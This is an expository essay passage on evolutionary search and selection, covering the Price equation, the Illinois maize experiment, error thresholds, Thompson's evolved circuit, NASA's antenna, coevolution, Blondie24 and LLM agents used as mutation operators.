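The agent chooses which earlier programs to study, edits the code, runs the tests, looks for the cause of any failure and tries again. It records a version only if that version is correct and at least as fast as the best so far. Many of its intermediate attempts are worse than the parent, so it can cross a fitness valley within a single variation step.

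Chen and colleagues used the agent to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models, on NVIDIA's graphics chips. One of its improvements required changing several numbers together, which an informed operator can do but a random one seldom does successfully. The program divided 2,048 units of the chip's fastest storage among 16 groups of threads: eight groups had 192 units each, four had 80 and four had 48. Measurements showed that the groups with 80 were running out while those with 192 had room to spare. The agent changed the allocation to 184, 88 and 56, keeping the total at 2,048. Raising only the 80 to 88 would have exceeded the limit. A mutation that altered one number at a time would first have had to lower the 192, which brings no benefit by itself. The new allocation made one form of attention 2.1 per cent faster and had no measurable effect on the other.

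The agent can also learn why a candidate failed. If it sees the individual results, Valiant's model no longer applies, and the agent could work out a parity function from them, as a human designer would. Such information helps in practice, but perhaps not by much. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), giving one such system, AHD Agent, two diagnostic tools brought its results one to two percentage points closer to the optimum.

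An agent can also perform crossover by reading both parent programs and combining their useful parts, instead of mixing them at random. *AgentGA* (2026) lets the agent choose what to transfer. Given two complementary strings from the Jump problem, an agent that understood the scoring could write the best string on the first attempt instead of after 256.

Agents have the same disadvantages as any biased operator. Aït Aoudia and colleagues warn that agents working independently tend to choose similar methods, so their system has a central model assign distinct ideas. It also hides the scores of earlier programs, because agents that see them tend to make small edits to an existing solution instead of trying the assigned idea. Chen and colleagues saw their agents get stuck in another way, alternating between fast programs that gave wrong answers and correct ones that were slow. Removing the component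 that detects such episodes and suggests new directions raised the final program's running time on one task from 18.4 to 34.6 microseconds. Removing the library of documents raised it only to 18.8, which suggests that for this task most of the useful knowledge came from the model's training or from its own tests.

Agents are also expensive to run, so they make far fewer attempts. Chen and colleagues' agent explored a little over 500 directions in seven days, whereas each Avida population tried millions of programs. By the rule of thumb, a search with 500 attempts needs at least about one in 500 to be an improvement. A trained model can often reach that rate where random mutation could not, but it is likely to miss a design it would propose only once in a million attempts.

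The operator may also change during the search. Altenberg predicted in 1994 that genetic programming would favour blocks of code that are especially likely to raise fitness when copied into a program, so that selection would gradually improve the variation as well as the programs. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes a more direct method in HyperAgents, a system that can rewrite some of its own variation operators. Its designers decide which operators it may change, and the evaluator stays fixed.

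## What must heredity preserve?

A rare improvement helps a search only if later candidates inherit it. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, made inheritance one of his three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

1. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

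Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the last condition is too strong because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring in this generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects reproduction by then, so only the trait has to be heritable. Inheritance doesn't have to be exact either, and Bourrat (2019) notes that none of the usual versions of the conditions includes such a requirement. Godfrey-Smith argues that, if the other conditions hold, offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation.

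A population can meet these conditions for change without improving for long. Godfrey-Smith deliberately left cumulative selection out of his definition, so a single round of breeding counts as evolution even if no later round builds on it. A gardener who once saves seed from the sweetest of a hundred melons has practised one-step selection, which can only pick from what already exists. In cumulative selection, each round starts from the survivors of the last. How far the population improves depends on how much of the parents' advantage their offspring keep.

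### The Price equation and the breeder's equation

George Price, whose theorem Altenberg used to analyse genetic algorithms, found an equation for the change in a population's average from one generation to the next:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a parent's value for some trait, and w is its number of offspring divided by the average number. Δz is its offspring's average value minus its own, and E means the average over all parents. The equation follows because a parent with twice the average number of offspring counts twice in the next generation's mean, which is therefore the average of w × (z + Δz). Since w averages 1, the average of w × z exceeds the old mean by the covariance of w and z.

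The covariance term is the effect of selection. It is positive if parents with high values have more offspring. The other term is the effect of imperfect inheritance, and it is negative if offspring tend to have lower values than their parents.

For example, suppose a population has an average score of 100 with a standard deviation of 5. A breeder chooses parents that average 110, roughly the top 6 per cent if the scores follow a bell curve, and gives them equal numbers of offspring. The covariance term is then +10. If the offspring average 104, the inheritance term is −6, and the population's average rises by 4 points.

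Breeders usually describe the same result with a simpler equation. Suppose that offspring keep, on average, a fixed fraction h² of their parents' distance from the population mean. This fraction is the heritability, and in the example it is 0.4. The inheritance term then takes back a fraction 1 − h² of whatever selection gained, which leaves

R = h²S

The response to selection (R) is the heritability multiplied by the selection differential (S), which is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population average. Here, R is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

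Heritability is below 1 whenever differences in score come partly from causes that offspring don't inherit. In an evolutionary algorithm that breeds game players, one such cause is luck. If skill accounts for 10 of the 25 units of variance in the scores and luck for the other 15, and offspring inherit all of the skill and none of the luck, the heritability is 10/25, or 0.4. Testing every player four times and averaging the results cuts the variance due to luck to 3.75, which raises the heritability to 0.73 even though the copying hasn't changed. Mutation and crossover also lower the heritability when they break what made the parents good.

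Five equal rounds of selection raise the average from 100 to 120, four standard deviations above where it began. A breeder could also look for individuals scoring 120 in the original population, where about one in 30,000 does. But their offspring would average only 108, because most of the parents' advantage came from causes they cannot pass on. To get offspring averaging 120 in one round, the breeder would need parents averaging 150. That is ten standard deviations above the original average, and about one individual in 10^23 scores that high.

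This calculation assumes that the chosen parents are 10 points above the current average in every round, so they average 114 in the second round and 126 in the fifth. It also assumes that the heritability, the spread of scores and the test stay the same. In reality, selection reduces variation, so later rounds gain less unless mutation or recombination supplies more.

The breeder's equation can also predict a change when none occurs. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples there are six parents, three of height 1 and three of height 2. Five of them have one offspring each, exactly like themselves. The sixth, which is tall, has seven offspring, four tall and three short. Tall parents average three times as many offspring as short ones, and the heritability across all six parents is 0.86, so the equation predicts that the average height will rise from 1.5 to about 1.7. But six of the offspring are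 tall and six are short, so the average stays at 1.5. The prediction fails because the parent with the most offspring passes on its height least reliably. Something similar happens in an evolutionary search if nearly every change to the best-scoring program breaks it. Godfrey-Smith suggests giving more weight to the parents that reproduce most when calculating the heritability.

### A century of selecting maize

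The agronomist Cyril Hopkins began a test of cumulative selection at the University of Illinois in 1896, four years before biologists rediscovered Mendel's laws of inheritance. He took 163 ears of one variety of maize and measured the oil in their kernels. Smith (1908) reports in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* that the oil content ranged from 3.84 to 6.02 per cent and averaged 4.70. The kernels of one ear are nearly alike, so Hopkins could analyse a few rows and plant the rest. He started a high-oil line from the 24 oiliest ears and a low-oil line from 12 of the least oily. Each line grew on its own plot, and the station chose each following year's seed by the same measurement. Hopkins also started one line for high protein and one for low protein.

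| Crop | High-oil line, average % oil | Low-oil line, average % oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| After 10 generations | 7.37 | 2.66 |
| 1947 | 13.45 | 0.76 |
| 1949 | 15.36 | 1.01 |
| After 100 generations | 20 to 22 | about 1 |

After ten generations, the average ear in the high-oil line contained more oil than any founding ear, and the average ear in the low-oil line contained less than any founding ear. The figures for the 1940s come from a maize geneticists' newsletter note, *Illinois chemical strains*. In *From Means to QTL*, Dudley (2007) reports that by generation 61 the selected lines were outside the range of any unselected maize. The high-oil line reached 22.4 per cent oil in later trials, though *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives about 20 per cent. Even the lower figure is more than 35 standard deviations above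 the founding average.

Other breeders have repeated the result. According to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*, selection raised the oil content of a population called Beijing High Oil from 4.71 to 15.55 per cent in only 18 cycles.

Dudley's main explanation is that many genes affect oil content and that the versions favouring oil were rare at first. He cites an estimate of 69 "effective factors", with the favourable version of each making up about 22 per cent of the copies in the original variety. If the factors were independent, the chance that a single pollen grain carried all 69 favourable versions would be about one in 10^45. No founding plant came close to having the full set, but selection and crossing could bring the versions together over many generations. Similarly, random 100-bit strings average 50 ones, and the best of a few hundred will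 have about 65, but the population includes a one at every position, so those ones could be combined into a string of 100.

Other geneticists think that rare versions of genes are not the whole explanation. Some argue that new mutations must have contributed. Others argue that some genes had no effect on oil at first but began to affect it as selection changed other genes. Dudley found evidence for such interactions between genes and could not rule out mutation.

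Heritability fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. The high-oil line still gained about 0.16 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.22 at the start. The breeder's equation implies that by then the selected ears exceeded the average by much more than they had at first. This was possible because the line's ears had become more varied.

The low-oil line stopped responding much earlier. Dudley reports no progress after generation 76, when the line had very little oil left to lose. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the halt to the difficulty of measuring such small amounts. Stephen Moose, who later led the experiment, gave a different reason in ProAg's *Low-oil Corn Finds New Market in Beer*. He said the station ended the low lines when their seeds would no longer sprout. He put the lowest workable oil content at 1.5 per cent, although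 the crops of the 1940s had less. He also said the station stopped growing the high-oil line once it was clear that it would not improve further. Dudley had found no limit after 106 generations, so the high-oil line must have stalled later than that.

After 48 generations, the station also began selecting part of each line in the opposite direction. Oil content fell in the reversed high-oil line, then rose when the station reversed the selection again seven generations later. In the reversed low-oil line, oil content hardly changed in the first two cycles but eventually rose. Long selection had therefore not used up the variation in either line.

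The Illinois breeders needed a chemical test and patience, but they didn't need to know which genes mattered. They pushed one trait to an extreme, but as the oil content of the high-oil line rose from 16.1 to 22.4 per cent, its starch content fell from 43.5 to 33.6 per cent. A maize kernel that is a fifth oil isn't better for most purposes, just as a high score on one test isn't general ability.

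### The error threshold

Selection also has to preserve what it has already gained. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for this. Suppose one sequence, the master, reproduces σ times as fast as every other sequence. It has L sites, and each site has a probability q of being miscopied. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − q)^L. The master survives in a large population only if its perfect copies outnumber the offspring of an ordinary competitor:

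σ × (1 − q)^L > 1

This gives a maximum length of about (ln σ)/q, where σ is the selective advantage and q is the error rate per site. With a tenfold advantage and an error rate of 0.001, that is 2.303/0.001, or about 2,300 sites.

| Sites | Chance of a perfect copy | Perfect copies for each offspring of a competitor | Master's eventual share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.7 | 30% |
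| 2,000 | 14% | 1.4 | 4% |
| 2,300 | 10% | 1.0 | almost 0 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.5 | 0 |

At 3,000 sites, the population loses the master sequence even though it is ten times as fit as any other. The maximum length depends on the logarithm of this advantage, so raising the advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the length, to 4,600 sites. Making the copying ten times as accurate instead raises it to 23,000.

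Too little mutation is also a disadvantage, because it produces few improvements. Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, quotes a 1977 paper by Eigen and Peter Schuster, who held that evolution is fastest at the threshold, but that a population loses its accumulated information if it crosses it.

Eigen's calculation assumes an unlimited population. *Critical Population and Error Threshold on the Sharp Peak Landscape* (Cerf, 2012) extends it to finite populations, which must also be large enough to keep the master sequence. If the sequence has 2,000 sites, a population of 100 would contain about four copies of the master, and a few unlucky generations could eliminate them all. The formula also assumes that the master is fitter than every other sequence and that the others are all equally fit. If fitness is instead the number of correct sites, heavier mutation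 lowers average fitness gradually, without a sudden collapse.

### Elitism and archives

A computer can avoid the error threshold because it can copy a candidate exactly. Many evolutionary algorithms use elitism, which means carrying the best candidate into the next generation unchanged, so the search cannot lose its best result however high the mutation rate is. In Mitchell's example, elitism would have kept the string with six ones.

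But elitism only prevents losses, and a search with too much mutation may still find no improvements. Suppose a program of 10,000 sites needs one particular site changed. At an average of one error per 1,000 sites, an offspring has about one chance in 22 million of getting that change and no others. At one error per 10,000 sites, the chance is about one in 27,000. Elitism keeps the best program in both cases, but finding a better one would take about 800 times as long at the higher rate.

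Elitism can also preserve a mistake. If scores depend partly on luck, the top scorer in a large population was probably lucky as well as good, and its score may keep out better candidates for many generations. Retesting the top scorer in each generation prevents this.

Keeping only the best candidate discards others that might have led to better ones. For example, a rule that kept only the fittest program would have rejected the harmful change that came just before EQU evolved in Avida. An archive stores earlier candidates so that the search can still choose them as parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, uses an archive for this purpose.

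An archive can greatly shorten the search on the Jump problem. Crossing the valley from 96 1s to 100 by mutation takes about 260 million trials if the search rejects the low-scoring strings in between. Suppose instead that the search keeps an archive of one string for every possible number of 1s, at most 101 strings in all, whatever their scores, and picks parents from it at random. From 96 1s, the search can then add the missing 1s one at a time, and it needs fewer than 60,000 trials on average.

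That success depended partly on the designer's choice to sort the strings by their number of ones. An archive sorted by some unrelated property, such as the pattern of the first seven bits, would usually fill with strings from the wrong side of the valley. An archive also diverts trials from the current best candidate to older ones. If the landscape is a single smooth hill, those trials are mostly wasted.

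Without an archive, a lineage can recover something it has lost only if variation produces it again. This is very unlikely for a long random sequence, though language models sometimes restore code that an earlier version of a program had dropped.

### Limited and unlimited heredity

Accurate copying is not much use if only a few types can be copied. The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith called heredity limited when the possible hereditary types are no more numerous than the individuals in a population, and unlimited when the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals. Some self-sustaining cycles of chemical reactions have limited heredity, because they can reproduce themselves in only a few forms. DNA has unlimited heredity, since even a stretch of 1,000 bases has about 10^602 possible sequences. The same machinery copies any of them, one base at a time, so a change to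 one base doesn't prevent the copying of the rest.

Mitchell's eight-bit strings have limited heredity because a modest population could contain all 256 of them, leaving evolution nothing new to find. Axelrod's 70-bit strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma count as having unlimited heredity because no population could hold more than a tiny fraction of the 2^70 possibilities. But however long the search runs, none of these strategies can base a move on more than the last three turns. A huge number of possible types is therefore not enough for capability to keep growing. The representation must also let candidates become longer or more complicated, as genetic programming does when it duplicates parts of a program.

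The longer a program gets, the more accurately it must be copied. At a fixed error rate per site, a program that keeps growing will eventually cross the error threshold, unless elitism protects it, and nearly all its offspring will be damaged. To maintain twice the length, it must halve its error rate. Living things have lowered their error rates with enzymes that proofread and repair DNA, while viruses that copy their genes without proofreading generally have short genomes. In an evolutionary algorithm, the designer can set the mutation rate to about one change per copy, whatever the program's length.

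Even then, longer candidates accumulate only if they score better. Avida's programs could grow, but the environment rewarded only nine logic functions. A program that performed all nine could improve further only by copying itself more efficiently, no matter how long it could grow.

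## What have evolved designs and players achieved?

Avida's organisms evolved a function that their designers could already write by hand. Other researchers have tried evolution on problems they didn't know how to solve, and some recorded in detail what they supplied to the process.

### A circuit without a clock

Most digital circuits keep time with a clock, a component that ticks at a steady rate. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) describes evolving a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can change by writing to its memory. He allowed the circuit 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells and no outside components. Many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses a cell in under five nanoseconds, so it could pass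 through all 100 in under half a microsecond, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100 microseconds.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of the 100 cells. Thompson began with 50 random strings, loaded each one into the chip, and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. A string's fitness was essentially the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. He copied the best string in each generation unchanged into the next and filled the other 49 places with offspring that had an average of 2.7 mutations each.

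Writing the evaluator took some care. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between zero and one, and nothing useful evolved. He also had to adjust the scoring so that a circuit that passed its input straight to its output would score zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits.

| Generation | What the best circuit did |
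|---|---|
| 0 | Gave a constant 5 volts, whatever the tone |
| 220 | Mostly copied the input |
| 650 | Stayed high for the slow tone, but still copied the fast one |
| 1,400 | Stayed mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast one |
| 2,800 | Separated the tones (now low for slow and high for fast), with rapid glitches |
| 4,100 | Separated the tones without visible errors |

The run continued to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else. It tested about 250,000 of roughly 10^542 possible strings. Thompson did not test the same number of random strings for comparison, but the table shows that improvements accumulated steadily rather than coming from one lucky find. The population had also become genetically similar before its fitness began to rise, so most of the improvement must have come from new mutations.

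To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values one after another and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them, and fixing one of them ruined its performance. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

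A circuit that relies on such effects may not work elsewhere. When Thompson moved the best string to another region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He expected trouble on a different chip, but he didn't test one. The circuit worked across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, its output for one of the tones was wrong a small part of the time.

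Thompson could not have designed this circuit on paper, because he would have needed equations for how all the pieces of metal and silicon in it interact. Engineers normally avoid this problem by dividing a circuit into modules and adding a clock. The circuit therefore meets the by-hand standard, although the task would have been trivial if its rules had allowed a clock, or a resistor and a capacitor. Thompson thought that a human design without these would need much more silicon, but admitted that a "genius designer" might prove him wrong. Measuring the chip provided the information about how those unconnected cells behave, which a simulation of ideal logic gates would not have contained.

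### NASA's evolved antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed a small antenna for each of its three satellites. Hornby, Lohn and Linden evolved designs with two algorithms. One evolved tree-shaped programs for constructing an antenna, and the other evolved lists of numbers describing an antenna's shape. The engineers chose the basic form, a bent wire, and supplied the simulator that predicted how each design would perform, but they didn't know which bends would work best.

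They built and tested the best antenna from each algorithm. Both outperformed the antenna the mission's contractor had designed by hand. The physical test played no part in selection, so it is better evidence than a high score in the simulator.

During the flight-qualification tests, the satellites' orbit changed, which altered the antenna's requirements. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA document, the algorithms needed only minimal changes. SpaceNews reports that the first design had taken about ten hours of computing and that the redesign took less than a month. The antennas that flew on 22 March 2006 came from this second round of evolution.

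The antenna meets the by-hand standard more convincingly than Thompson's circuit does, because a professional had attempted the same job. But the comparison was with only one contractor's antenna, so it doesn't show that evolution can beat the best possible human design. Much of the advantage probably came from the number of designs tried, since a simulator can score millions and an engineer can work through only a few dozen.

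### What counts as human-competitive

The first evolved antenna shared the gold award at the first Humies (2004), an annual competition for human-competitive results from evolutionary computation. The judges originally used eight criteria from Koza's work, and an entry had to meet only one.

In 2026 the organisers reduced the eight to four. The list on the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* page now accepts a result if it

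1. would qualify today as a patentable new invention,
2. appears in a peer-reviewed journal as a new scientific result, regardless of how it was created,
3. is better than the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty, or
4. wins a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

The new criteria are stricter than the old ones, which accepted a result "equal to or better than" earlier human work, a past invention that evolution had rediscovered, or a player that merely held its own. A result that duplicated a twentieth-century patent, as several of Koza's 36 did, would have qualified under the old criteria for that reason alone, but would now have to qualify in some other way.

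The Humies' *Call For Entries* for 2027 also sets an "arms length" standard, under which someone other than the entrants and their close associates must judge that a result matters. If most of a result's quality seems to come from deep learning, the judges consider only its use of evolutionary computation or its contribution to the field. This rule separates how good a result is from whether selection produced it.

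Recent winners differ a good deal on this second question. The 2025 gold award went to Elliot Meyerson and colleagues for RHEA, which its developer, Cognizant (2025), describes as combining and refining solutions designed by experts. Selection can improve on every expert in such a system, but the experts supplied much of the material. The 2026 gold award went to *AutoNumerics-Zero*, in which Esteban Real and nine colleagues evolved programs for calculating mathematical functions. This problem suits evolution well because researchers can use a slow calculation to many decimal places to measure the error of any faster method, including one that no mathematician has thought of.

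### Competition as an evaluator

A designer can also let candidates evaluate one another. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* gives the example of chess, where nobody can measure the quality of a strategy without opponents to play it against. If the opponents evolve too, the standard rises as they improve, and the designer never has to meet it herself. This process, called coevolution, restores some of the changing environment that Calvin wanted.

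The computer scientist Daniel Hillis used evolutionary selection to search for the shortest sorting network for sixteen numbers. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. Five comparisons can sort any list of four numbers: first and second, third and fourth, first and third, second and fourth, and finally second and third. They turn 4, 3, 2, 1 into 3, 4, 1, 2 after two steps and into 1, 2, 3, 4 after four.

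He first scored each network by the percentage of test lists it sorted correctly. Networks soon evolved that sorted nearly all of them. Most tests then no longer distinguished between candidates, and the search got stuck. If one network fails on 1 per cent of lists and another on half a per cent, a hundred random lists often won't show which is better.

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, therefore made the tests evolve too. The "parasites" were sets of test lists that scored points when networks failed to sort them. Whenever the networks shared a weakness, lists that exposed it spread, giving an advantage to any network that corrected the weakness. Hillis found that this kept the search from getting stuck at local peaks. His best network had 61 comparisons, compared with 65 without parasites.

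The best human design, from the 1960s, has 60 comparisons, so Hillis's result fell just short of the best-human standard. A later evolutionary search improved on half a century of published networks for larger numbers of inputs. Its designers had first used the symmetry of the problem to break it into easier parts, so they deserve some of the credit. Both projects could check their final results reliably, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list of numbers. For sixteen inputs, testing all 2^16 (65,536) such lists is enough to prove a network correct.

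### How competition fails

When candidates serve as tests for one another, they can all improve on those tests without getting better at the task. This can happen in several ways.

One problem is cycling. Suppose a population plays rock-paper-scissors and everyone starts with rock. Paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. Every new champion beats the one before it, but after three rounds the population is back where it started. Researchers can detect cycling by playing the current champion against its ancestors. They can also prevent some of it by keeping a "hall of fame" of old champions as opponents. That makes progress steadier, but players evolved with a hall of fame have lost to players evolved without one.

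Another failure is loss of gradient, which occurs when one side gets too far ahead. If the parasites contain only lists that every network fails to sort, all the networks score zero and selection cannot favor any of them. One remedy is to reward parasites most for defeating some of the networks instead of all of them.

Players that evolve against each other can also all stay mediocre. If none of them can play an endgame, none is penalized for playing endgames badly, and a mutant that plays them well may gain nothing because its games end before that stage. Luck has a similar effect. Pollack and Blair evolved a backgammon player by repeatedly testing a mutated copy of the current champion against it. In their first version, the player improved quickly and then became mediocre, because lucky novices kept replacing better players. Because backgammon uses dice, it can take hundreds of games to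 show which of two similar players is stronger. Pollack and Blair removed part of the luck by having the players play pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed.

The revised version improved but still lost most of its games against PUBEVAL, an outside program trained on the preferences of human experts. The share it lost fell from 100 per cent to about 67 per cent over 20,000 generations, and then its play began to falter. Games among the evolving players alone could not have shown this progress or its limits.

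Coevolution isn't always better than a fixed source of opponents. In the board game Othello, scoring candidates against randomly generated players produced significantly stronger play than having the candidates play each other. The random opponents were weak, but they were varied and did not change along with the population.

### A free lunch for champions

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to some kinds of coevolution. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready consider self-play, in which players train together to produce a champion that then faces an unknown opponent. They score the champion by its result against the opponent's best reply.

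A small game shows the difference. The champion must choose move a or move b, and the opponent has two replies to each. Each of the four combinations is a win or a loss for the champion, so there are 16 possible games. Suppose the champion may examine only two combinations before choosing, and always makes the best choice it can from what it has seen.

| Combinations examined | Games in which the chosen move beats both replies |
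|---|---|
| One reply to a and one reply to b | 6 of 16 |
| Both replies to a | 7 of 16 |

In the second method, the player chooses a if a wins both times, which happens in four games. In the other twelve it chooses b, which beats both replies in three of them. The player therefore chooses a safe move in seven games. Complete knowledge would do no better, because neither move is safe in the other nine. In the first method, a move that beats one reply may then lose to the other.

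Here, unlike in ordinary search, one method can be better than another on average, because the champion's score depends on the opponent's best reply, which the player may never have seen. Wolpert and Macready show that a method can save effort by abandoning a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than another move whose replies are all known. They also show that the theorem still holds for typical coevolution in nature, which produces no champion for a final contest. Service and Tauritz, in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, later found another case where it fails.

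The result is more modest than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that some training methods are better on average but not that a particular evolutionary algorithm is one of them. Wolpert and Macready also warn that random pairing during training usually can't guarantee that the chosen move avoids the worst possible result. The no-free-lunch theorem was never an obstacle to evolving a checkers player, since checkers is a single, highly structured game. Dembski's note *Fitness among competitive agents* nevertheless treats the evolution of checkers players, along with Wolpert and Macready's theorem, as an attempt to get around it.

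### Blondie24

Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel evolved the best-known of these checkers players, later called Blondie24 after one of its online usernames. Samuel had chosen the features that his checkers program weighed, and Chellapilla and Fogel wanted to do without such expert advice. They describe the system in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* (2001).

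The program chose moves by looking ahead, using a procedure called minimax. It listed its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on to a set depth, judged the final positions, and assumed that each side would play its best move. The neural network that judged the positions evolved, but the minimax procedure did not. The network received the contents of the 32 playable squares and returned a number between −1 and 1, where higher meant better for the player. An ordinary piece counted as 1, and the value of a king evolved along with the network's 5,046 weights and biases.

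Evolution started with 15 networks whose weights were small random numbers. Each parent in a generation produced one offspring by changing every weight w as follows:

new σ = σ × exp(0.0839 × N₁)

new w = w + new σ × N₂

N₁ and N₂ are random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each weight has its own step size σ, which determines how much the weight is likely to change. Offspring inherit σ, so selection can tune the weights and, indirectly, the size of their mutations.

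The 15 parents and 15 offspring then played one another. Each network played five games as red against randomly chosen opponents, which made 150 games per generation and an average of ten per network. A win scored one point, a draw zero and a loss minus two, and the 15 networks with the most points became the next parents. Chellapilla and Fogel based selection only on these totals and did not assign credit to individual moves. The computer scientist Allen Newell had doubted that the results of whole games contained enough information to learn from in a reasonable time, and most learning programs therefore tried to assign credit to individual moves.

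*Co-evolving checkers-playing programs using only win, lose, or draw* (Chellapilla and Fogel, 1999) reports that an earlier player reached a rating of 1750 after 100 games against people, making it a Class B player, two classes below expert. The later run took 840 generations, or about 126,000 games, over six months on a 400-MHz desktop computer. Its best network then played 165 games on a gaming website over two months. The two researchers entered its moves without telling opponents they were playing a computer.

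| Opponent's rating | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1800 | 44 | 5 | 2 |
| 1800 to 1999 | 40 | 15 | 9 |
| 2000 to 2199 (expert) | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 2200 and above (master) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Chellapilla and Fogel averaged the rating over 5,000 random orders of the games, because the order affects a rating on this system. The average was 2045.85, an expert rating and higher than that of 99.61 per cent of the site's rated players. Their standard error of 0.48 measures only the variation from reordering the games, and a different set of 165 games could have changed the rating much more. A separate match against Chinook, the world-champion checkers program, supported the estimate.

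The programmers supplied the look-ahead search and fed the difference between the two sides' pieces directly into the network's output. They also designed the network's first layer to examine every square block of the board from 3×3 up to 8×8, which built in the assumption that nearby squares are related. HPCwire (2000) therefore overstated the case when it wrote that the program had to teach itself "without help from the outside world – including from the programmers". A sceptic can reasonably ask whether the look-ahead and the piece count account for most of the program's playing strength.

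Chellapilla and Fogel tested this by playing the network against a program that used the same search but judged positions only by counting pieces. When both looked eight moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, the network won ten of 14 games, lost one and drew three. In 12 of the games, the players began to shuffle back and forth, so Blitz98, a strong commercial-style checkers program, had to finish them. The result suggests that the network had an advantage of about 400 rating points, which would put the piece-counter near 1650, in Class B. The search and piece count supplied to the network could therefore beat many people on their own, and evolution raised the program from Class B to expert.

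The network is slower than simple counting, so Chellapilla and Fogel also ran games in which each program had two minutes per move. The piece-counter usually looked at least two moves further ahead, but the network still won eight games, lost two and drew four. They call this a decisive defeat, but by their own significance test, equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided about 11 per cent of the time. There is good evidence that evolution improved the judgement of positions, but weaker evidence that the improvement was worth the extra computing time.

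They also overstate how little information the program had. They compare its task to learning a game without being told its object or who has won. But the look-ahead gave every winning position a value of 1 and every losing position −1, so the program had the object of the game built in, but no advice about how to achieve it.

The researchers did not know which features of a position matter enough to make an expert, and they could not identify them in the finished network either. They report no games of their own against it. A player rated above 99 per cent of a site's users would beat most people who build checkers programs, so the network probably meets the second standard, beating its designers at the task. It falls well short of the third. The best human players had ratings in the high 2600s, and Chinook, which used features chosen by experts, a library of openings and perfect information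 about endgames with up to eight pieces, had 2814.

### AlphaStar's league

Competition among many players later produced much stronger results, though selection contributed less to them. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight without seeing the whole map. It placed above 99.8 per cent of the game's officially ranked online players.

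AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. Its networks then played in a league of main players and "exploiters", which were trained to find the main players' weaknesses. DeepMind regularly froze copies of the networks and kept them as opponents. A main player that lost the ability to beat an old strategy would soon face it again, which made cycling through the same strategies less likely. The exploiters, like Hillis's parasites, kept the tests difficult.

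But the networks improved by reinforcement learning rather than by leaving mutated offspring. Reinforcement learning here used the results of games to calculate how to adjust all of a network's weights, a method known as gradient learning. A main player continued from its own earlier weights even if another player had done better, and DeepMind periodically reset exploiters to the network that had learned from people. The league therefore had a population, an archive and competition, but little of the differential reproduction that natural selection requires. AlphaStar is good evidence that competitors can set a standard beyond their designers' own play, but much weaker evidence about what selection can do. It also began by learning from human games, which Blondie24 did not.

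### The cost of a test

These projects were possible because their tests were quick. Thompson's circuits took five seconds each to evaluate, so 250,000 tests fitted into a few weeks. At one test a day, the same run would have taken nearly 700 years. Chellapilla and Fogel's computer played a game of checkers in about two minutes. The test results were also hard to dispute. An oscilloscope showed whether the circuit separated the tones, engineers could measure a finished antenna, and the rules of checkers determine who has won.

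Such tests exist because the tasks are narrow. Blondie24 would need a new goal, and probably another long evolutionary run, to play "suicide checkers", in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins. None of the systems comes near the fourth standard, which is being more capable than the designer across many tasks. To select for that, a designer would need a test that covers many abilities and is quick enough to run many thousands of times.

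## When a language model writes the variants, what does selection add?

Thompson's circuit and Blondie24's network changed at random between generations, so nearly all of their improvement had to come from selection. A language model makes far better-informed changes, and it may write a good program whichever parent it starts from. If so, Altenberg's analysis implies that choosing fitter parents would add almost nothing, even if the search beat every human result.

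### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

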